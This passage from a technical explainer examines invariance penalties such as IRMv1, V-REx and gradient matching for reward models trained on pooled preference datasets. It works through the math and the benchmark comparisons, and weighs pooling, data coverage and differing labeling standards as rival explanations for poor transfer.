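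Computing the penalty on held-out pairs can reveal the second solution. If a model with margins of about 10 misranks 5 percent of those pairs, the slope on them is about 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.25, far above its value on the training pairs.

### Estimating the penalty from small batches

A small batch gives a noisy estimate of g_e, and squaring that estimate overstates the true square on average by the variance of the estimate. In the HH-RLHF and SHP example, the squared estimate from a batch of 64 pairs would average about 14 times the true penalty. The noise also grows with the size of the margins, so the model could reduce the penalty by shrinking them, which leads toward the first empty solution.

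Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by using two independent batches from the same environment and multiplying their slopes:

$$\widehat{g_e^2} = \Big(\tfrac{1}{b}\sum_{i \in A} m_i\,\sigma(-m_i)\Big)\Big(\tfrac{1}{b}\sum_{j \in B} m_j\,\sigma(-m_j)\Big)$$

Here A and B are the two batches, each with b pairs. The errors in their slopes are independent and cancel on average, so the expected value of the product is the true squared slope. In their sample code, Arjovsky and colleagues shuffle the examples from each environment and assign them alternately to the two batches. The estimate can be negative in a single step, which is normal.

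The unbiased estimate is still noisy. With two halves of 32 pairs, its standard deviation in the length example is about 27 times the true penalty. Averaging over about 700 steps would reduce the noise to the size of the true penalty. Penalties on shortcuts that vary as little as length therefore need large batches or long training.

### V-REx and MM-REx

V-REx compares the losses themselves. It adds the variance of the sources' risks to their average:

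$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K} R_e + \beta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K}\big(R_e - \bar R\big)^2$$

K is the number of sources, R̄ the mean of their risks and β the penalty strength. The original version uses the sum of the risks where this one uses the mean, which only changes the scale of β. To see what the penalty does during training, take the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The term that involves the gradient of R̄ drops out because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, which leaves

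$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K}\Big[\,1 + 2\beta\big(R_e - \bar R\big)\Big]\nabla R_e$$

V-REx is pooled training with weights that change as the model learns. A source's weight is above 1 when its loss is above average and below 1 when its loss is below average. Suppose two sources have losses of 0.45 and 0.65, and β is 10. The mean is 0.55, so the weights are −1 and 3. The negative weight reverses the gradient of the easier source, so training raises the loss on its pairs.

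The weight turns negative when a source's risk is more than 1/(2β) below the mean. Training then pushes that source's risk up until it reaches this threshold, where the weight returns to zero. The model can raise the loss by becoming less confident, by giving up a shortcut that worked especially well in that source, or by unlearning something true. The penalty is intended to remove the shortcut, but it does not distinguish between these cases.

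The V-REx paper argues that higher training losses are sometimes necessary. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 71.5 percent accuracy in training and 68.7 percent in the test environment, slightly better than IRM. Minimizing the worst training risk without negative weights gave 88.9 percent in training and 22.3 percent in testing. The researchers acknowledge that these figures come from settings tuned on the test environment. They also warn that V-REx cannot distinguish a poor fit from unavoidable noise, so it may lead to bad predictions on a source that differs from the others only in having more careful judges.

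For a reward based only on length, at its best pooled margin, the variance of the risks across sources, which V-REx penalizes, equals the average IRMv1 penalty. In the 80 and 90 percent example, both are 0.0075. The two penalties differ when some sources are harder than others. Suppose a stable feature picks the preferred response 75 percent of the time in one source. In another source, half the pairs tie on that feature and the judges choose at random, while the feature is still right 75 percent of the time on the other half. The best margin is the same in both sources, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero there. But the risks are 0.56 and 0.63, and their variance is 0.0011. This is about 20 times the variance that length produces between HH-RLHF and SHP, so on real preference data V-REx might mostly even out differences in difficulty.

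MM-REx, from the same paper, is a minimax version. It minimizes the worst weighted combination of risks, where the weights add up to 1 and may go down to a chosen minimum λ_min:

$$L_{\text{MM}} = \big(1 - K\lambda_{\min}\big)\max_e R_e + \lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{K} R_e$$

With λ_min = 0, only the worst source counts, as in Group DRO. With two sources and λ_min = −1, the worse source has a weight of 2 and the better one −1. These weights stay the same however close the two risks are, and swap abruptly when the other source becomes the worse one. The V-REx weights change gradually, which may explain why the researchers found the variance version more stable and effective.

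### Gradient matching

Other methods compare the direction in which each source would change the model. They are easiest to see for a reward model with a linear final layer, r(x, y) = v · φ(x, y), where φ is the vector of features and v the vector of weights. Let Δφ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other one. The margin is v · Δφ, and the gradient of a source's risk with respect to v is

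$$G_e = -\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[\,\sigma(-m)\,\Delta\varphi\,\big]$$

The IRMv1 slope is v · G_e, which measures only the part of the gradient G_e that points along the current weights v. A source can therefore pass the IRMv1 check even if changing the direction of the weights would lower its loss. Gradient matching uses the whole gradient.

*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) compares four such methods. Inter-gradient alignment (IGA) penalizes the variance of the gradient vectors across environments. Fish rewards a large inner product between these vectors. Fishr computes the variance of individual examples' gradients within each environment and penalizes differences between these variances. AND-mask sets a component of the gradient to zero if its sign differs across most environments, without adding a penalty.

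These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same shortcut. For example, at the first training step, all weights are zero. Suppose there are two features, each equal to 1 if it favors the preferred response and −1 otherwise. Length, the shortcut, favors the preferred response in 80 percent of pairs in one source and 90 percent in the other, while a stable feature favors it in 75 percent of pairs in both.

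| Method | What it compares | Length | Stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Average gradients | −0.30 and −0.40, so it adds a penalty | −0.25 and −0.25, no penalty |
| Fish | Inner product of average gradients | Contributes 0.12 | Contributes 0.06 |
| Fishr | Variance of gradients within each source | 0.16 and 0.09, so it adds a penalty | 0.19 and 0.19, no penalty |
| AND-mask | Signs of average gradients | Same sign, so it stays | Same sign, so it stays |

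IGA and Fishr penalize the variation in the shortcut's strength between sources. Fish rewards length twice as much as the stable feature, because both sources have large gradients in that direction. AND-mask does not mask length, and it would not do so in the five real datasets compared earlier either. It would mask a cue whose effect reverses between sources, such as slang, but it would also mask refusals if their effect reversed.

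*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020), which introduced AND-mask, argues against simply averaging gradients because an average can combine several patterns that each hold in only some environments, like a logical "or". The paper also says that AND-mask itself is unlikely to be practical for every application. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports that Fish ended with higher gradient inner products than pooled training on all six datasets where the researchers tracked them. This confirms that Fish changes the gradients as intended, but high agreement between gradients is not evidence against a shortcut that all sources share.

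*Fishr* (2021) presents its method for image classification, motivated by the idea that learning should progress similarly in every domain. In language models, all four methods have the problem that their gradients depend on how the network scales its features. Doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves every reward unchanged but doubles the gradient for that weight. IRMv1 and V-REx don't have this problem because they use only margins and losses.

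### A training loop

A training loop for a reward model with IRMv1 could work as follows.

1. Draw the same number of pairs from each source, for example 64, and split them at random into two halves.
2. Score both responses in every pair and compute the margins.
3. For each source, compute the average loss and the slope −mean(m σ(−m)) in each half, then multiply the two slopes.
4. Average the losses and the products over the sources, multiply the second average by λ, add the two and update the model.
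5. Keep λ at zero during a warm-up period, then raise it.
6. Regularly compute the loss, the accuracy and the slope on held-out pairs from each source.

V-REx uses the variance of the sources' average losses in place of the product of slopes. Drawing equal batches from each source matters because a small source would otherwise contribute too few pairs to estimate its slope or risk. But the model then sees a small source's pairs more often and may memorize them sooner.

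The warm-up is necessary because a new reward model starts with margins near zero, where the IRMv1 penalty is already at its minimum. For the stable feature that is right 75 percent of the time, with λ = 100, the total objective rises from 0.69 to about 1.0 as the margin grows, then falls to 0.56 at the best margin. Without the warm-up, gradient descent would keep the margin near zero. Training on the pooled data first moves the margin past this peak.

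Experiments in the V-REx paper support this reasoning. On Colored MNIST, both V-REx and IRM were very sensitive to when the penalty was increased, and the best results came from increasing it sharply after about 100 passes through the data. Increasing it earlier pushed the model toward constant predictions. If the increase came later, the network had already begun to memorize examples and the penalties no longer gave a useful signal. The researchers suggest raising the penalty when the gap between training and held-out performance begins to grow, but they derived this rule from the same runs and had not tested it on another task. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model that already has useful features, so it probably needs much less training before the penalty is raised.

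Kamath and colleagues note that there is no established way to choose λ. The V-REx researchers searched values from 100 to 1,000,000 on Colored MNIST. With a penalty this strong, the whole objective needs a smaller learning rate, or the first steps after the warm-up can ruin the model. Huh and Baidya recommend the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a second, linear term for each source and adjusts its coefficient according to how far the slope is from zero. This method works with a moderate penalty of about 10. On one of their tasks, it lowered the test loss of IRMv1 from 0.69 to 0.51, close to the 0.47 of an ideal model.

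IRMv1 and V-REx require little extra computation. Arjovsky and colleagues' code computes the slope by automatic differentiation and then differentiates it again, but the formula for preference pairs uses only the margins, so one ordinary backward pass is enough. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because developers often process a large model's batch in small pieces and add up the gradients, while these penalties depend on averages over all the pieces. One solution is to score the whole batch first without storing gradients, compute the slopes or risks, and then process the pieces with the right weights. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the extra scoring pass increases training compute by about a third.

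Gradient matching needs a separate gradient vector for each source. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each vector takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Developers can shrink the vectors by training only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. With 20 million adapter parameters, each vector takes 40 megabytes. Matching gradients only in the final layer takes even less memory and computation, because G_e then has a few thousand components and a simple formula, but it leaves out how the sources would change the rest of the network.

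## The case for pooling the data and tuning well

An invariance penalty needs large batches and a well-chosen strength, and it usually lowers accuracy on familiar data. A developer could put the same effort into broader data, a better pretrained model and more careful ordinary training. Supporters of this approach think a reward model fails on new data mainly because it has learned too little. Broad data contains more pairs in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and a good pretrained model makes the real signal easier to learn. Even Arjovsky and colleagues think pooled training has a good chance of working when people label the inputs consistently.

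### DomainBed and WILDS

The best-known evidence for this view comes from image classification. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, compared pooled training with 13 other methods on seven datasets, using a benchmark called DomainBed. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all the environments but one and tested on the one left out, leaving out each environment in turn. They tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty strength, for each method. They ran the whole comparison three times and trained 58,000 models.

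The results depend on the rule used to pick the best of the 20 combinations. One rule uses held-out data from the training environments. Another uses data from the test environment, which a developer would not have for a new source. The table shows accuracy in percent under both rules.

| Method | All seven datasets, chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, chosen on training environments | All seven datasets, chosen on test environment | Colored MNIST, chosen on test environment |
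|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 66.6 | 51.5 | 68.7 | 57.8 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 52.0 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| V-REx | 65.6 | 51.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.9 | 61.1 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 51.5 | 69.2 | 58.6 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM and V-REx beat pooled training by about 10 points, but only if the researchers used test data to choose the settings. With the other rule, the advantage disappeared. (These Colored MNIST figures average over several test environments, including some where color still predicts the label, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

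Over all seven datasets, IRM and V-REx did slightly worse than pooled training under the first rule. Nearly all of that gap comes from DomainNet, where they trailed by about 7 points. On the other six, the three methods' averages are within 0.4 points of each other. CORAL, which penalizes differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the features, had the highest average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method beat pooled training by more than one point under any rule, but their figures show CORAL 1.8 points ahead under a third rule, which leaves out each training environment in turn. They found none of the improvements statistically significant.

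The network mattered more than the method. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised the average accuracy of pooled training from 62.8 to 66.6 percent. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that accuracy on familiar data largely determines accuracy on new data, and they recommend pooled training or CORAL.

However, DomainBed is a weak test of the situation in which IRM should help. In the first version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) noted that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment changes how images relate to labels. In the others, a dog is labeled as a dog whether it appears in a photograph or a sketch. Ahuja and colleagues' analysis predicts no clear advantage for IRM in such cases, so the near tie is expected. Preference datasets may be different, because different judges could label the same pair of responses differently.

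*WILDS* (2020) covers ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, three of which involve text or code. In Amazon, a model predicts the ratings in product reviews, and the score is its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. In CivilComments, the score is accuracy on the worst group of comments, and in Py150, the model completes Python code from new repositories. The researchers tuned the penalties on separate validation data with a shift similar to the test data's, which should have given IRM a fairer chance than DomainBed's usual rule.

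| Task | Pooled training (%) | CORAL (%) | IRM (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

IRM scored lower than pooled training on Amazon and clearly lower on Py150, where results barely varied between runs. It gained 10 points on CivilComments, but the researchers attribute this to their implementation, which sampled the minority group more often, rather than to the penalty. Pooled training with the same sampling might have gained as much.

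These comparisons date from 2020, and pooled training has improved since. *ERM++* (2023) adds more tuning and a better starting model, and it averages the model's weights over many training steps. With these changes, pooled training beat all the recent specialized methods in the paper's DomainBed comparison.

### What pretraining contributes

If better starting models explain most of the progress, comparisons between training methods could be misleading. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, using a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on some 400 million captioned images. Before fine-tuning it on five of the DomainBed datasets, they measured how closely it matched each test image to the text of its correct label, then split the images into well-matched and poorly matched groups.

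| Method | All test images (%) | Well matched (%) | Poorly matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model without fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Pooled training | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| Weight averaging (MPA) | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| Features kept near the pretrained ones (MIRO) | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| Weights and outputs kept near the pretrained ones (CLIPood) | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
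| Training that includes the test environment | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Teterwak and colleagues found that plain pooled training made the model 6 points worse on new environments than no fine-tuning, because it overwrote features that already worked. Methods that limited this damage, without comparing environments, scored 8 to 13 points higher than pooled training. CORAL, which does compare environments, scored no higher. The study did not test IRM or V-REx. It used each method's recommended settings, so a better-tuned pooled baseline might have come closer to the best methods.

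Accuracy also depended heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. Every method did poorly on the poorly matched images, where the best scored almost 19 points below a model trained on the test environment. The gap was largest for poorly matched photographs from wildlife cameras, on which CLIPood reached 19.9 percent and the model trained on the test environment reached 83.2. A reward model probably has the same weakness for any quality its language model never learned to recognize, such as whether a specialized proof is correct.

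### Transfer between preference datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested a similar idea on reward models. They used three helpfulness datasets (the helpful part of HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (the harmless part of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on all three datasets in its category. With a single training source, there would have been no sources to compare using an invariance penalty.

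For the main experiments, the researchers split each training set in half and trained a small reward model, with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, on the original labels of the first half. This model then estimated the preference probabilities for the second half, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model learned from those estimates. The setup imitates a future in which people can no longer judge the output of stronger models, but it means that most of the results describe training on a weaker model's labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained 8-billion-parameter models on the original labels.

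Their method, representation anchoring, adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{y} \frac{1}{d\,T_y} \sum_{t=1}^{T_y} \big\lVert h_t(x,y) - h^{0}_t(x,y) \big\rVert^2$$

Here L_pref is the preference loss, and the outer sum covers the two responses in a pair. T_y is the number of tokens in response y, h_t the last layer's features at token t, and d the number of those features. A frozen copy of the pretrained model supplies the reference features h⁰_t. The extra pass through this copy lengthened training by about 14 percent.

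The table shows the share of pairs that each 8-billion-parameter model ranked correctly on datasets it had not trained on. "Original" means training on the original labels, "weak" means training on the small model's labels, and "anchored" means training on the small model's labels with the penalty.

| Trained on → tested on | Llama, original | Llama, weak | Llama, anchored | Qwen, original | Qwen, weak | Qwen, anchored |
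|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → HH-RLHF helpful | 61.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 73.5 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 67.6 | 72.1 |
| HH-RLHF helpful → HelpSteer3 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| HH-RLHF helpful → UltraFeedback | 71.5 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 71.3 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
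| UltraFeedback → HH-RLHF helpful | 64.7 | 62.7 | 66.6 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 65.2 |
| HH-RLHF harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 88.5 |
| HH-RLHF harmless → RAIL | 90.2 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → HH-RLHF harmless | 64.9 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 65.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 81.2 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 82.4 |
| RAIL → HH-RLHF harmless | 70.2 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 69.2 |
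| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | 96.5 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Average | 75.4 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 73.8 | 74.3 |

Anchoring improved 17 of the 24 transfers and raised the average by 0.9 points. The gain was 1.6 points on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. The largest gain was almost 7 points, for Llama transferring from HelpSteer3 to HH-RLHF. The researchers had used this same configuration to choose the penalty strength, although they chose it by accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself. They tried three strengths and the weakest did best, so an even weaker penalty might have worked better.

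Anchoring also raised accuracy on the training dataset's own test set by 1.1 points on average. The model improved as much on familiar data as on new data, so the penalty probably made it copy fewer of the small model's mistakes in general. This fits the view that good ordinary training carries over to new sources, but is weak evidence that anchoring removes shortcuts. Le and colleagues did not report anchoring with original labels, where there would be fewer mistakes to avoid.

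Simpler tuning methods achieved part of the gain. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping raised accuracy from 54.4 to 56.8 percent on HH-RLHF and from 68.7 to 70.2 percent on UltraFeedback. Penalizing changes to the weights themselves raised it to 57.1 and 72.9 percent, respectively, which beat anchoring on UltraFeedback but not on HH-RLHF. For Qwen, early stopping made transfer worse.

Even reward models trained on original labels lost accuracy on new datasets, scoring an average of 5.2 points lower than models trained on the target dataset. The loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF lowers the harmlessness figure because models trained on RAIL ranked its pairs more accurately than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself (96.5 percent versus 89.3 percent for Llama). The datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labeling, and Le and colleagues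 say their experiments cannot separate these causes.

### Coverage as a rival to shortcuts

One possible cause is that a training set contains too few of the comparisons that matter in the test set. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, express this as a quantity they call connectivity:

$$\lambda_{\text{conn}} = \inf_{f,\,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f - g)}$$

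f and g are two possible reward functions, and Δf is the difference between the scores that f gives to the two responses in a pair. The denominator measures how much f and g disagree about test responses to the same prompt. Connectivity is low if some pair of reward functions disagrees on the test responses but nearly agrees on the training comparisons, because the training data then provides little evidence about which function is right.

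They prove a lower bound on accuracy that combines connectivity with the true reward r*:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \sup_{k>0}\Big[\Pr\big(|\Delta r^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C_n}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}\Big]$$

The first term is the share of test pairs whose true scores differ by at least k. Such pairs are easier to rank because a small error does not reverse their order. The second term limits the share that estimation errors could cause to be misranked. D is a constant, and C_n depends on the model's complexity and shrinks as the number of training pairs n grows. Greater connectivity and larger true margins therefore both help.

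Pukdee and colleagues then trained a linear reward layer on the frozen features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all four reward models on UltraFeedback prompts and responses, with new labels from a separate Skywork reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
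| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP has the smallest margins but transfers better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to SHP's higher connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many safety comparisons, whereas UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Under this explanation, a reward model trained on HH-RLHF does worse on UltraFeedback because its training data left some of the relevant weights uncertain. If shortcuts were the cause, the model would have learned some weights precisely, but those weights would reflect habits of the HH-RLHF judges.

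The two explanations predict different effects of more data. Errors from poor coverage shrink with more pairs from the same source, and shrink faster if the new pairs are more varied. Errors from the judges' habits remain no matter how many pairs they label. Measuring transfer from HH-RLHF at 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 pairs could help distinguish the two explanations.

Some shortcuts are a coverage problem. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 98 percent of training pairs. The data then barely distinguishes a reward for quality from a reward for length. If each feature is worth +1 or −1, the average squared difference between these two rewards is 0.08, compared with 2 when quality and length are unrelated, so connectivity is 25 times lower. Adding pairs in which the better response is shorter would solve this without an invariance penalty.

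The evidence for the coverage account is still thin. It comes from only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF has a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but about the same accuracy. The bound also assumes that the training and test labels follow the same true reward, so it doesn't cover judges with different labeling habits. In the experiment, the training labels came from four sources and the test labels from a fifth, so differences in labeling could account for part of the gaps.

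### Curated mixtures and learned weights

Developers who pool preference data rarely use all of it equally. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm* and found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70 to 80 percent of the labels in four of them. They built UltraMix from the best parts of all five, using prompt ratings and the reward model's scores to remove noisy or redundant pairs. UltraMix is 30 percent smaller than the best single dataset, yet models trained on it did better on key benchmarks.

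This result concerns policies trained with DPO, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models. The selection method could also preserve shortcuts. If the reward model that checks the labels favors long answers, it will more often confirm pairs where the longer answer won.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for each training pair from its effect on the finished reward model. They start with equal weights, train the model and measure its loss on a set of labeled target pairs. They then differentiate through the training process to compute how a small change in each weight would have changed that loss, and adjust the weights to lower it. V-REx also changes weights during training, but it gives all pairs in a source the same weight and uses no target data.

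The main test used 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site that pits chatbots against each other, to train for a target set of science, mathematics and programming (STEM) questions. Learned weights gave a loss of 0.578 on held-out STEM pairs. TRAK, the best of the methods that only select pairs, reached 0.619. Weighting all pairs equally gave about 0.68, hardly better than the 0.69 from giving every response the same score, so the large pool of general preferences had taught the model very little about how confident to be on STEM questions. Two other selection methods tended to keep pairs in which the preferred response was longer when they kept only a small share of the data, and their losses rose sharply.

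Other experiments in the paper are also evidence against simply adding data. When Driss and colleagues added 110,000 pairs labeled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human comparisons, the equally weighted mixture did no better than the human comparisons alone. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source alone. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion, which saves compute.

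The method needs labeled pairs from the target, and the STEM test used 6,796 of them. A developer who has these no longer has the problem IRM is meant to solve. Still, a few hundred may be enough to help. Driss and colleagues found that using 250 target pairs to learn the weights and the rest for ordinary training gave a lower loss than using them all for ordinary training. If a developer can afford target labels, the method is probably a better use of effort than an invariance penalty.

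Broad data has not made reward models reliable across different kinds of preference. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 current reward models on 1,097 chat, writing, reasoning and safety cases whose prompts call for different preferences. The best model picked the right response from the candidates only 49.3 percent of the time.

### A shortcut that most of the pool shares

The strongest reply from supporters of invariance is that pooling can dilute a shortcut but cannot remove one that points the same way in most of the mixture. The longer response is preferred in 59, 56 and 56 percent of pairs in Le and colleagues' three helpfulness datasets, and in 43, 38 and 34 percent in their three harmlessness datasets. If a developer pooled all six training sets, the longer response would be preferred in about 53 percent of pairs. The best margin for length alone would fall from 0.36 on the helpful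 part of HH-RLHF to 0.11, but it would still favor long answers, and ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change it.

In this case, a good reward model can do better because the prompt usually shows whether helpfulness or harmlessness is at stake. It can learn to favor longer answers to ordinary questions and shorter ones to dangerous requests. Within each category, however, length correlates with preference in the same direction in all three datasets, so the transfer tests could not detect a model that relied on it. The anchoring penalty, which keeps the features close to their pretrained values, does not prevent this reliance either, because it does not constrain the final layer that turns the features into a score. That layer can give weight to length if the features already encode it.

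An invariance penalty would hardly help with length here, since 59 and 56 percent are too similar for it to detect much. The case for a penalty is stronger for cues that reverse between sources when the prompt does not show which preference applies. Slang may be such a cue, since it helps a comment on Reddit but hurts a reply in HH-RLHF. SHP has more than twice as many pairs as HH-RLHF, so a reward model trained on both could learn to favor slang in general. Drawing equal numbers of pairs from each source would reduce this effect without a penalty, but if three of four pooled sources reward slang, equal sampling would still favor it.

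## The case that preference datasets apply different standards

On a third view, many differences between the datasets arise because crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Reddit users answered different questions. Pooling the data and applying an invariance penalty both assume instead that the datasets measure the same thing with different errors. A reward model that learns from all the datasets needs to know which question each label answers. Without that information, pooling blends the answers, and the penalty may remove features that the judges had good reason to weigh differently.

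### How the labels came about

For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. Bai and colleagues ran two versions of the task. In the helpfulness version, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness version, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so the other response counts as preferred. The workers mostly applied their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful". They did little fact-checking and often favored responses with links that didn't work. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest stated preference. On a sample of about 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time.

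To build UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues showed GPT-4 four responses to the same instruction at once. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score, and explained its ratings. The researchers averaged the four scores to train a reward model. None of the four scores measures whether the request should have been answered. In a test on 400 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges 59.7 percent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Judges could also declare a tie, so chance agreement was 33 percent and the 59.7 percent figure isn't comparable with the 63 percent for HH-RLHF.

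The labels in SHP come from Reddit scores (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one) and posting times, not from people who labeled the pairs directly. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so SHP's page on Hugging Face says that a higher score is evidence of preference only if the comment was posted later than its rival. (One line on the page gives the opposite rule, probably by mistake.) Voters can see the current score, which influences them, and the page warns that independent votes might produce different labels. It also warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

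The wording of the question can affect the reward model even when the judge and the responses stay the same. GPT-4 also gave each UltraFeedback response a single overall score, without seeing the other three responses. When Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM on these scores instead of the averaged ones and kept the rest of the training data, its accuracy on WebGPT fell from 65.2 to 62.0 percent. Its accuracy on the other three test sets changed by at most one point.

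### Different pairs and different labeling rules

Two preference datasets can differ in the pairs they contain or in their labeling rule, which is the probability that judges prefer one response given the prompt and both responses. For example, the pairs in HH-RLHF are chatbot replies, while those in SHP are human comments. Labeling rules differ if judges pick the more helpful response in one dataset and the less harmful response in another.

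If the datasets differ only in their pairs, IRM's assumption holds, because the shared labeling rule is the best predictor in every dataset. Ahuja and colleagues showed that a penalty then adds little to training on the pooled data.

If two datasets use different labeling rules, the same pair of responses can have a different correct preference probability in each, and a reward model that sees only the text cannot give both. IRM can then keep only the features that relate to the label in the same way in every dataset, and these may not be the features that matter.

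IRM fits only approximately even when judges disagree only about a shortcut, which is the most favorable case for a penalty. Suppose all judges care equally about quality. In one source, they ignore length and pick the better response 90 percent of the time. In a second source, where length is unrelated to quality, they also add 2 to the log-odds of the longer response. These judges pick the better response only 77 percent of the time, so the link between quality and label differs between the sources even though all the judges value quality equally. The problem is small when the shortcut is weak. With a length bonus of 0.5, similar to the largest best margins for length in real datasets, the judges in the second source pick the better response 89 percent of the time.

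The cleanest way to separate the two kinds of difference is to have several groups of judges label the same pairs. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) approximates this with reward models, each trained on a different source, such as WebGPT or HH-RLHF. The models scored the same responses, and their score distributions differed. This is weak evidence of different standards, because the preference loss leaves the average score arbitrary and the models were also trained on different pairs.

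### An example where the penalties prefer length

An invariance penalty can do harm even if judges agree about what quality is. Suppose that labels agree with quality in 90 percent of pairs in source A and 70 percent in source B, while the longer response wins 75 percent of the time in both. One reward model uses only quality and another uses only length. If a model scores the response with more of its feature higher by a, and that response wins a share q of the pairs in source e, the risk in that source is

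$$R_e(a) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-a}\big) + (1 - q)\,a$$

The risk is lowest at a = log(q/(1 − q)). For quality, this is 2.20 in A and 0.85 in B. For length, it is 1.10 in both, so length passes the IRM test and quality fails.

Pooled training selects quality over length because quality gives a lower loss. The average share for quality is 80 percent, which gives a scale of 1.39 and a loss of 0.500, compared with a loss of 0.562 for length.

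The penalties change this ranking. With a single feature, the IRMv1 slope in each source is a(σ(a) − q), and the two risks for quality differ by 0.2a. Averaged over the two sources, the penalties on quality are

$$P_{\text{IRMv1}} = a^2\Big[\big(\sigma(a) - 0.8\big)^2 + 0.01\Big], \qquad P_{\text{V-REx}} = 0.01\,a^2$$

At a scale of 1.39, both penalties on the quality model are 0.0192, while those on the length model are zero. If the scale stayed at 1.39, the length model would have the lower total once the penalty strength passed (0.562 − 0.500)/0.0192, or about 3.2. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking the scale, so the switch happens at a slightly higher penalty strength. The table shows the quality model at the point where its total reaches 0.562, the length model's total.

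| Penalty | Scale of quality | Average loss | Penalty on quality | Penalty strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 1.18 | 0.504 | 0.0156 | 3.7 |
| V-REx | 0.89 | 0.522 | 0.0079 | 5.1 |

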